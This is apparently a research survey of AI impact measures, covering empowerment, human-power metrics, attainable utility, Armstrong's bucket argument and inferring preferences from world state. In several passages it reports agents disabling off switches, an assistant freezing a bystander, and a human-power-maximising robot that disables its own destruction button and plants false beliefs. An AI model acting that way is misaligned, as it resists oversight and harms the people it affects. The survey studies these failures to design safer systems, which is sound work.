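Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should also look after the empowerment of the people around them. Their *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* combines three quantities that roughly correspond to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws: the human's empowerment, the human's influence over the robot, and the robot's own empowerment. Taking the key now carries a penalty of 1.17 bits because it lowers the human's empowerment. Some evidence suggests that people mind such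 losses. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and did better at a control task when their empowerment was high.

People can also lose control through ignorance. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which is based on the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which is based on the effects the agent believes they have. If the door is unlocked but the person believes it is locked, their objective empowerment is 3.17 bits and their subjective empowerment is 2 bits. A robot that protects only objective empowerment has no reason to tell the person that the door is unlocked.

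### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment depends on how many outcomes someone can bring about and how reliably, but not on which outcomes. Krakovna and colleagues consider this a serious gap in any penalty on lost empowerment. Their example is an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The swap makes some states unreachable and others reachable, and if it adds as many as it removes, the penalty is zero.

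Suppose the agent can put whatever is on the belt in any of eight places. It has just had its one chance to swap the sushi for a vase, and the swap can't be undone. It has eight possible outcomes with either object, so its empowerment is 3 bits whether or not it made the swap. Relative reachability compares the states one by one. In a model with these 16 states, the swap makes the eight sushi states unreachable, a loss of 1/2. The eight vase states it makes reachable don't offset that loss.

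Krakovna and colleagues also note that an agent that maximises empowerment would have an incentive to interfere, for example by keeping the customer from eating the sushi. They don't see how to define a measure based on empowerment that avoids this.

The gap is just as wide when a robot protects a human's empowerment instead of its own. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a case where the robot chooses between two control panels for a person who has three steps to act. The first panel has seven switches that do nothing anyone cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second panel lets the person bring about only one of four things they might want, at any of the three steps, or not at all, so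 there are 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore provides the useless switches. Adding switches or time strengthens this preference without limit. The example is contrived, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that real environments are similar in that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

### When helping one person costs another

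A robot that does protect its user's options may take them from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this loss for a bystander, a person who shares the environment but whom the assistant isn't there to help. They use "effective" empowerment, the mutual information between the bystander's next few actions and the state that follows, without taking the maximum. They add it up over time with later steps counting for less, and call the total J. The bystander's disempowerment is

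D = J(reference assistant) − J(actual assistant)

The user and the bystander behave according to the same rules in both cases, so a positive D is due to the assistant.

Yang and colleagues argue that D can detect losses that reachability misses. For example, an assistant might open and close a building's doors on its own schedule. The bystander may still end up in every room at some point, so no state has become unreachable, but the bystander's own actions no longer determine which room comes next.

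They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Some of the assistant's actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. D is positive if the assistant chooses these actions more often than the reference assistant does and the resulting losses exceed anything the bystander gains from the assistant's other actions. Applying this condition to a building with a bottleneck therefore requires knowing how often the assistant blocks it, not just that it exists.

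Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each head for a goal square and get a new goal whenever they reach one. The researchers measure empowerment over the next three steps and use an assistant that acts at random as the reference. The assistant being tested learns either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective includes the bystander. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

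| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

How much an assistant gained from freezing people depended on its objective. An assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user, probably because it treated those movements as noise. An assistant that maximised empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. In other layouts, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the run.

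The rates measure how often bystanders lost empowerment but not how much, since any positive D counts. They also depend on which assistant is used as the reference. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it never helps the user. This counts as disempowerment because the reference is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by accident. It would not count if the reference were an assistant that does nothing.

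Because effective empowerment leaves out the maximum, it depends on what the bystander tends to do. Someone who always takes the same route scores low even if every other route is open, so an assistant could block the other routes with almost no effect on the score.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, with equal weights. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals. They say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise, and the assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do.

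### From outcomes to goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count goals instead of outcomes. A goal is a set of states that someone might want to bring about, such as all the states in which the room is clean. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

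W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all the goals on the robot's list, and the robot never estimates which of them the person has. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham use 2.

If the person is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose, W is log₂ k. Nine reachable cells therefore still give 3.17 bits if each cell is a goal. A panel of useless switches adds nothing to W because no goal on the list involves them.

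Because of the exponent, the measure is higher when a person can achieve outcomes reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can achieve any given outcome with probability 1/2. The sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. Ordinary empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always shows which option the person chose.

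The metric also allows for human error. Suppose a person picks the right item from a menu less often as the menu gets longer, which Heitzig and Potham model with a rationality parameter β. With ζ = 2, the best number of items is about e^β − 1. If β is 2, the best menu has six items and gives the person 1.1 bits. With a hundred items, the person chooses correctly only 7% of the time, and W falls to −1.1 bits. A robot that maximises ordinary empowerment would keep adding items.

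For an impact limit, the most useful consequence is that the robot is cautious about orders nobody can take back, without any rule that mentions irreversibility. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out when it should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each extra step reduces the value of achieving the goal by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, and starts again when the two answers differ, this rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly.

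In a small 2025 simulation, a locked door separated a person from most of the grid, and the robot's list of goals contained every open cell. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The result is encouraging, but opening the door would also have raised ordinary empowerment, so the experiment doesn't show that counting goals is a better measure.

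The result now depends on which goals are on the list. The list seems at least as "semantically loaded" as people's habits, how often people act on them, and what people expect of one another, which Heitzig and Potham say are the only significantly loaded parts of their 2025 model. If no goal on the list involves the vase, breaking the vase isn't penalized. If the list contains every possible state of the world, the useless switches and the dust count again. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from language models, which have learned from large amounts of text what people tend to want. That avoids asking any particular person, but it still brings in human preferences.

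Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues prove how the two kinds of measure are related. They define goal revelation as how much an observer could learn, from what happens, about which goal a person was pursuing. It can't exceed the person's empowerment. If no two goals can be achieved together, it also can't fall below a minimum that rises with the person's power. High power then guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but the reverse isn't true.

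Goal revelation isn't a safe substitute for power either. Suppose two buttons each bring about a different goal 90% of the time, and someone swaps the wires. An observer can still work out which goal the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person now never achieves that goal.

Even in worlds without useless switches or crossed wires, which state is best often depends on the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 58% of the worlds, and on both goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by power in only 42%. Robots that maximised different measures would therefore often make different choices.

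### Power shared among many people

With several people, someone has to decide whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper derives its answer from axioms. For instance, it mustn't matter who the people are, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement. These and similar requirements lead to

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

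where the sum is over people, W is each person's power, and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. The 2026 paper also adjusts W slightly, so that goals achieved later count for less.

If two people have 1 bit each, enough for one free choice between two goals, and ξ is 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 and P is 0. If one of them loses that last choice, their term alone is 1, so P is negative however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 for this reason and compared the result to a minimal individual right.

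The protection weakens as the group grows. With three people at 1 bit each, P is −0.58. If one falls to 0 bits while the other two rise to 3, P is −0.32, so the robot prefers the change. The 2026 paper proves that the robot won't trade away one person's last bit for gains to k other people if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In a city of a million, this requires a ξ of about 20, and no physical fact determines whether ξ should be 1 or 20.

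Other parameters set how much weight the robot gives to the future, to steady power over time and to risk. Heitzig and Potham call these parameters normative, and they also expect the problem of who counts as a person to arise.

The metric was designed for a robot to increase, not as a limit on a robot with some other task. But the paper mentions that it could be used as a constraint, for example by requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting value. The paper warns that there may be no course of action that satisfies this requirement. A volcano or a pandemic could lower total human power whatever the robot does, so the constraint would need the kind of baseline that relative reachability uses.

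In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a robot that increases human power usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made cooperation easier. These are odd properties for a safeguard, since whether people can get rid of the robot depends on its own estimate of its usefulness.

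### Grading agents, and losses that leave every option open

A regulator could use an agent's own empowerment as a warning sign instead of a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, suggest it as one way to grade how much an agent can affect its environment. On their scale from 0 to 1, an agent that can only observe is close to 0, one with limited impact scores below 0.33, and one that can reshape its environment scores at least 0.67. They combine this grade with the kind of environment, so an agent with little control over physical objects gets the same overall rating as one with complete control over a simulation (E.3 on a scale that ends at E.5).

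Klyubin and colleagues' measure is in bits and has no fixed upper limit, so it needs rescaling to give a score between 0 and 1. One option is to divide it by the highest value that the agent's actions would allow, but then a thermostat with two working settings would score 1. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel largely avoid this problem by also considering how significant the environment is, which they define by its effect on what people value most.

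People can also lose out while keeping every option they had. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one of their examples, a person who wants to save a forest asks a chatbot to write a comment for a public consultation. If the comment misstates their position, they have lost something, even though they could still have written the comment themselves.

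An empowerment penalty would not detect this, because the person's actions could still have led to all the same outcomes. Heitzig and Potham's metric might detect some of it, since it uses the probability that a person would actually achieve a goal. But it would need a model of how people behave when a chatbot drafts their letters.

Sharma and colleagues rated the potential for such harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. A serious risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe kind, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average. But some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had written for them, and said things like "it wasn't me".

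### Where human values come in

Most of these measures are independent of the task reward, but most of the later ones depend on human preferences.

| Measure | What someone has to supply besides a model of the world | Reward-independent? |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (Klyubin and colleagues) | Sensors and a time horizon | Yes |
| Bystander disempowerment (Yang and colleagues) | How people behave, who counts as a bystander, a reference assistant | Yes, but it needs a model of people who pursue goals |
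| Goal revelation (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues) | A list of goals, how likely each is, how people pursue them | Of the task reward only |
| Human power, 2025 (Heitzig and Potham) | A list of goals, people's habits, expectations and rationality, a dislike of inequality | Of the task reward only |
| Human power, 2026 (Heitzig and Potham) | A list of goals, a model of behaviour, axioms about fairness, time and risk | Of the task reward only |
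| Grades of impact (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) | How much the environment matters to people | No |
| Situational disempowerment (Sharma and colleagues) | What the particular user values | No |

Depending on human preferences may be less of a problem than it seems, as long as the preferences aren't only the designer's. A list of goals drawn from millions of other people's writing probably includes keeping vases intact, even if the designer forgot about them. The list will have different mistakes from the designer's, such as missing a goal that few people write about. It can also share mistakes with the reward if both come from the same language model.

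## The case that irreversibility depends on what people value

Even if a designer leaves people's goals out of a penalty, they still have to choose the sensors, the model or the reference agent. Stuart_Armstrong argues that human preferences have to enter somewhere, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on what people care about. In his 2019 example, a robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. If the robot takes the fastest route, it kicks the bucket into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

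Armstrong describes three cases. If the bucket held ordinary water and people care only about the amount, the robot can reverse the kick by dipping the bucket back into the pool. If the water was carefully balanced for an industrial process and people care about the salts, someone can restore the balance, but only with a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath that the owner's husband took before he died and people care about the exact molecules, nobody can ever undo the kick.

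### The argument step by step

1. The kick is physically the same in all three cases, because the same water ends up in the same pool.
2. Whether anyone can undo it depends on which properties of the water they have to restore.
3. Nothing about the bucket or the pool determines which properties those are. That depends on what people care about.
4. The robot can't play safe by protecting everything that someone might conceivably care about. Almost every action displaces some molecules for good, so the robot would never move.
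5. It must therefore kick the bucket in some cases and not in others, and only people's preferences distinguish these cases.
6. So any usable measure of irreversibility or low impact needs some information about human preferences.

The fourth step shows that two requirements in Yudkowsky's older definition conflict. He requires a safe impact measure to capture changes to every variable "a human might care about" without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. Someone might care about the molecules, so a measure that meets the first requirement, read literally, fails the second.

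Armstrong thinks that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so the robot needs to know only part of what they value.

The third step is the easiest to attack. The three buckets may be identical, but one is in a world with a factory that needs the water, and another is in a world with a grieving owner. A measure that covered the whole world could in principle tell these cases apart. However, a robot that learns of the owner's attachment from a diary has learned a preference. The objection works only if the difference also shows up in something other than a preference, such as a factory breaking down.

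### Weights, replacement costs and predictions

In the comments on Armstrong's post, Krakovna describes two ways for an impact penalty to reflect the bucket's value. The designer can lower the penalty's overall weight if the task is urgent, such as putting out a fire. The designer can also give particular states or goals their own weights, based on how much the bucket's contents matter in themselves.

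Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty tracks three goals: a full bucket, a full bucket with the original salts, and a full bucket with the original molecules. Before the kick, the bucket meets all three goals, so each has a value of 1. Afterwards, the robot needs two steps to refill the bucket and 20 to restore the salts, and it can never recover the molecules. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values fall to 0.81, 0.12 and 0.

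| Weights on the goals | Penalty for the kick |
|---|---|
| All on the amount of water | 0.19 |
| All on the salts | 0.88 |
| All on the molecules | 1 |
| Equal | 0.69 |

With equal weights, the penalty is 0.69 for each of Armstrong's buckets. If the robot gains 0.5 from kicking a bucket, it won't kick even the one holding ordinary water, and if it gains 0.8, it will also kick the one holding bathwater. Changing the overall weight can't fix this, because all three penalties change together. The unequal weights do fix it, but someone has to know which row applies.

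Krakovna doesn't consider this a serious problem. She thinks an impact measure can depend on values, as long as it requires less information about preferences than learning everything people value would. Armstrong replied that in that case they fully agreed.

Michael Cohen, another commenter, suggests that using a broad set of goals might produce suitable penalties without this information. For most goals, a bucket of water is about as good as any other with the same composition. If a goal requires the water, the loss is roughly the cost of replacing it. The method would therefore give a mixture more protection if it were expensive or widely useful. Cohen was unsure whether the method would work this way in practice.

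A measure based on most goals would protect the industrial water but not the bathwater, which is cheap and useless for nearly every goal except its owner's. Cohen's claim about "most goals" also depends on how the goals are sampled. If each goal assigns a random value to every exact arrangement of molecules, nearly every goal distinguishes between two buckets of the same composition. The claim is plausible for goals like those of people. Cohen also proposed inferring which large-scale features people seem to care about and penalizing irreversible changes to those.

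Donald Hobson tried to choose the features without reference to people. In his test, the robot has an hour to act and another hour to undo the effects. An action counts as reversible if some second action would bring the world close to how it would have been had the robot done nothing. The comparison uses only quantities whose current values narrow down the future in a simple way. In an idealised solar system, total energy is perfect by this standard because it never changes. The positions and velocities of the large bodies are nearly as good. The velocities of random dust specks are much worse, and a scrambled code computed from the position of every object is useless within a second.

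The test works well if someone is about to pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor that will explode with the wrong salts. Many good quantities depend on the reactor, including the level of radiation in the atmosphere, so refilling the bucket with pool water doesn't undo the kick. If someone was going to tip the bucket into the pool anyway, the kick makes no difference to any good quantity.

Armstrong answered that reversibility does resemble entropy, since people want to return to a macrostate they consider the same as the old one, but what they consider the same varies. Someone who needs any liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in place of the bathwater, while the bathwater's owner would accept no substitute. Hobson replied that the test refers only to future consequences, and that the energy involved in those consequences could be a simpler guide to their significance.

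Each of them is right about his own example. An exploding reactor affects nearly everything around it, but the loss of the bathwater may affect nothing outside its owner's mind. Hobson's test can also protect things nobody cares about. Hobson mentions that a rock's crystal structure today reveals its structure next year, which makes it a fairly good quantity for the test, so a robot that crushes gravel underfoot might fail. Hobson called the proposal a rough sketch and wouldn't have been surprised if nothing like it worked.

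### Impact as a change in what agents can achieve

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alex Turner, who proposed attainable utility as the basis for an impact penalty, argues that people find an event impactful when it changes how well they can get what they want, even if it hardly changes the world. Losing a set of keys moves only a few grams of metal, but it can ruin someone's day. A commenter gives the opposite example of a pile of money that moves more than four light years, from the Moon to Alpha Centauri, which makes no difference to someone who couldn't have reached it in either place.

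Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines bad impact as a decrease in people's ability to achieve their goals, and impact in general as any change in that ability. Making one paperclip has little impact because nearly everything else remains possible, while turning the planet into paperclips has a large impact. Measuring this for all of humanity would be complicated, so Turner uses the agent's own abilities as a proxy. The penalty therefore depends only on what the agent could do, even though the definition of impact depends on what people want.

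Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent this reward:

r(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of goal i, the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Doing nothing is written ∅, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

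Suppose three auxiliary goals have attainable utilities of 8, 5 and 7 if the agent does nothing, which total 20. If breaking a vase lowers the second utility to 2, the penalty is 3/20 × λ, or 0.15λ. If taking a master key raises all three by 4, the penalty is 12/20 × λ, or 0.6λ.

The penalty counts gains as much as losses because penalizing only losses can fail to stop the agent from disabling its off switch, as it did in Krakovna and colleagues' tests.

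Comparing single steps can still miss most of the effect. Suppose the agent stays on only if it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is then 1 instead of about 250. Turner and colleagues therefore simulate inaction after each option, as with the vase dropped from a building.

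### Tests with goals that mean nothing

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grid worlds. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase on the belt | Pallet |
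|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, no simulation | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
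| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The agents used 30 random goals, but five were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving a few preserves many others. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it counted gains and used the stepwise baseline. The table is therefore better evidence for those two design choices than for attainable utility itself.

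The grid worlds had only dozens of states, and random goals of this kind become less sensitive to the loss of reachable states as the number of states grows. Suppose an agent can reach any of n states and stay in whichever one a goal values most. If travel time doesn't matter, the best of n random values averages n/(n + 1). In a room with ten vases, breaking the first cuts the number of reachable states from 1,024 to 512 and lowers this average by only 0.001. Breaking the last vase cuts the number from two to one and lowers the average by 0.17. Relative reachability, by contrast, penalizes breaking the first vase most. In a house full of objects, a patient agent with random goals would have almost no reason to spare any particular one.

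SafeLife is a much larger game, where learning to pursue goals that assign a random value to every observation would have taken far too long. Turner and colleagues therefore let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number. They used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The test measured damage to patterns of green cells, which did not affect the task reward.

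On an easy building task, the agent caused 28% as much damage as an ordinary agent, but on a version with more green cells it caused 63% as much and earned less reward. On a task that involved removing red cells, it caused about 75% as much. When the researchers replaced the learned number with a random formula applied to the picture, damage fell only slightly on three of the four tasks. The method also did poorly with more than two auxiliary goals, and the researchers couldn't explain why. If λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

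Turner and colleagues also prove that reversibility limits how much attainable utility can change. Suppose an agent can, with certainty, get from one state to another in k steps and back in k steps. For any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable utilities of the two states then differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With SafeLife's γ of 0.97, the limit is 1 for one step and 8.8 for ten, while an irreversible change can make a difference of up to 33. But an irreversible change may make no difference if the auxiliary goal doesn't depend on what the agent destroyed.

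### Whether random goals keep values out

The goals in these experiments don't depend on anyone's preferences, so the penalty is reward-independent. In the thread, Armstrong objected that random goals may or may not depend on the salts or molecules, so the agent might protect the bucket unnecessarily or kick it when it shouldn't. Turner replied that kicking the bucket changes most attainable utilities and that leaving it alone carries no real risk. In a realistic robot, the goals would also concern what its sensors register, so there would be no need to think about molecules. Armstrong then added to his post that the robot must sometimes be willing to kick the bucket.

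Krakovna summed up the objection as a dilemma. If the auxiliary goals contain information about human preferences, the penalty isn't value-agnostic and Armstrong should have no complaint. If they don't, the penalty may be the same for a bucket someone treasures and a bucket nobody wants. Turner called the summary cogent but said there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure should do.

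Turner wants to stop an agent from taking so much control that people can no longer get it to do what they want. This limit may let the robot kick the bathwater into the pool, as long as its owner can still correct it afterwards. The limit doesn't need to refer to the owner's feelings, because an agent that seizes control becomes better at pursuing nearly any goal, even a meaningless one.

This is a good reason to expect random goals to detect large gains in power, and the off-switch test supports that expectation on a tiny scale. But like empowerment, random goals don't distinguish gains that people want from gains they don't. A penalty strict enough to stop a robot from stealing the master key may also make it refuse the key when the owner offers it.

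Turner suggested that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent from ruining things without assuming anything about the agent's objective. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, Evan Hubinger doubts that impact measures can do this.

*Conservative Agency* suggests a compromise that uses some information about values. A designer could first train a robot to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and then use these as auxiliary goals while it does something more ambitious. The robot would tend to avoid damaging vases or making a mess. The designer would still have to think of including vases, but nobody would have to list every possible accident. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* adds that small errors in auxiliary goals are probably less dangerous than small errors in the goal an agent maximises.

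### Adjusting the penalty after each violation

The 2026 generalisation of attainable utility relies on judgments about right and wrong. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, "overseers" replace the auxiliary goals. An overseer can be anything that scores actions, such as a small language model that looks for dishonesty. The penalty Δ adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default action. The agent chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action. After each step, the program adjusts λ:

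λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't, α is the rate of violations the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η and α are both 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore stays level only if one step in ten is a violation.

The paper proves that the long-run rate won't exceed the target, whatever situations arise. The proof assumes that the default action is always safe and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. In a test on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based adventure games with moral choices, a language model counted the avoidable ethical violations. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

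| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Violation rates were also close to their targets in a test on coding tasks.

The method removes the need to guess λ, but someone has to define a violation, and the program has to be able to detect one. The method is also poorly suited to irreversible harm, because λ rises only after a violation has happened. The paper acknowledges that controlling a long-run rate doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes. Keeping the average violation rate at 5% is not enough if one violation can destroy something irreplaceable.

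### Inferring preferences from how people left the world

Krakovna also mentioned in the thread that nobody may need to enter the weights by hand, because a robot can infer preferences from the state of the world it finds. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for doing this. People have usually been using a room for some time before a robot arrives. If a vase is still standing in the middle of a room that someone often crosses, that person has probably been avoiding it.

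Their program considers different rewards that Alice might have been pursuing. Each is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For each set of weights θ, the program calculates the probability that Alice would have left the world in the state s₀ that the robot finds:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past, s₀ | θ)

The sum covers everything Alice could have done during the previous T steps, assuming she usually chooses better actions over worse ones. The program picks the weights that make s₀ most probable and combines the resulting reward with the robot's task reward.

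Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would walk into it on half of all crossings, and someone who does care would do so on 1%. After ten crossings, the vase is still intact with probability 0.001 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that Alice cares about it.

Shah and colleagues compared the method to relative reachability and to a penalty for any change in the features. They tuned each method's balance between the task reward and the added term.

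| Test | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Use a battery for the train, as told | Pass | Partly | Partly | Pass |
| Use a battery for the train, without being told | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
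| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The battery test is the most relevant to Armstrong's argument because people want the robot to do something irreversible. The train stops unless someone gives it a new battery, and nobody replaces used ones. Both penalties count the used battery as a side effect. The inference program inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, and it used another battery.

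The method failed when the vase stood on the robot's route but far from Alice's. Alice couldn't have broken that vase, so its being intact was no evidence that she cared about it. When the program didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes she might have taken past the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

This approach could distinguish some of Armstrong's buckets. Most people would throw away old bathwater, so if a bucket of it has stood by the pool for years, its owner is probably attached to it. If the husband died yesterday, the bucket has not been kept long enough to give the robot this evidence. The program would also need a feature that distinguishes this water from other water, and Shah and colleagues wrote their features by hand.

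*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places the idea in a general theory of learning from human choices, which treats the state of the world as one of those choices. If a carpet beside a paved path is spotless, people have presumably chosen not to walk on it, so a robot should keep off it too.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the handwritten features with features learned by a neural network. Other networks work backwards from the observed state to infer what probably came before it. From a single snapshot of a simulated two-legged runner balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well. With ten snapshots of the runner moving forwards, it earned about half the reward of an agent trained on the true goal. For running backwards, it did worse than a simple rule that rewards staying close to the average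 snapshot. These simulations tested skills, so they don't show that the method prevents side effects outside grid worlds.

The state of the world can also be misleading about what people want. As Lindner and colleagues point out, a room may be messy because its owner is too busy to clean it. When many people share a place, its state may not be what any of them wanted. People also depend on things they never arranged, such as the oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their program wouldn't infer a preference for oxygen. This limitation hardly matters for a household robot but could matter for a more capable system.

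### How much a limit needs to know about people

In the 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna said it was "probably not possible" to build an impact measure that is both value-agnostic and useful, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. A huge penalty on every action would be value-agnostic but useless, because the agent would do nothing. It is harder to find a penalty that separates useful plans from disastrous ones without using information about what people want.

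The bucket and similar examples make Krakovna's judgement plausible but don't prove it. Nobody seems to have published an argument for the opposite view since. Recent measures rely more on human judgments, such as which goals to include in Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power and what counts as a violation in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*.

Krakovna said that information about preferences could determine how the model represents the world as well as set the weights on states, but was unsure whether this would be any easier than learning human values in general. A separate penalty might at least be easier to interpret, because people could see which part of the reward is there to keep the agent's impact low.

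## Choices that physics leaves open

In his bucket argument, Armstrong assumes that nothing about the water itself determines when two states count as the same. Physicists have debated almost the same question since the 1870s, when J. Willard Gibbs worked out what happens when two gases mix.

### When mixing changes nothing

A partition divides a box into two equal halves containing gas at the same temperature and pressure. Someone removes the partition, and the gas on each side spreads through the whole box. If the halves held different gases, the entropy rises by nR ln 2, where n is the total number of moles (one mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules) and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. If they held the same gas, the entropy stays the same.

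The increase doesn't depend on how different the gases are. Mixing two almost identical gases produces as much entropy as mixing two very different ones, but if the gases are identical, the increase drops to zero. Physicists call this sudden drop the Gibbs paradox.

Jaynes (1992) argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* that Gibbs had already resolved the paradox. If the gases are different, restoring the original state means returning every molecule to the half it came from. If they are identical, putting the partition back is enough, because each half then has the same temperature, pressure and composition as before. The gases' physical behavior therefore doesn't change suddenly when the entropy of mixing drops to zero. The drop comes from a change in "what you and I mean by the words 'restore' and 'reversible'".

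Jaynes illustrates this with an invented discovery. Suppose argon consists of two kinds of atom that nobody can yet tell apart. Physicists treat it as one gas, say that mixing two samples produces no entropy, and predict every measurement correctly. In the next century, someone discovers a metal, "whifnium", that lets one kind of argon through and stops the other. Pistons made of whifnium and a second metal with the opposite property can extract work TΔS from the mixing, where T is the absolute temperature and ΔS is the entropy of mixing for two different gases. Physicists now have to say that mixing the two kinds raises the entropy, even if every atom follows the same path as before. Both entropy figures are correct, because each gives the right value for the work people can extract with the tools they have at the time.

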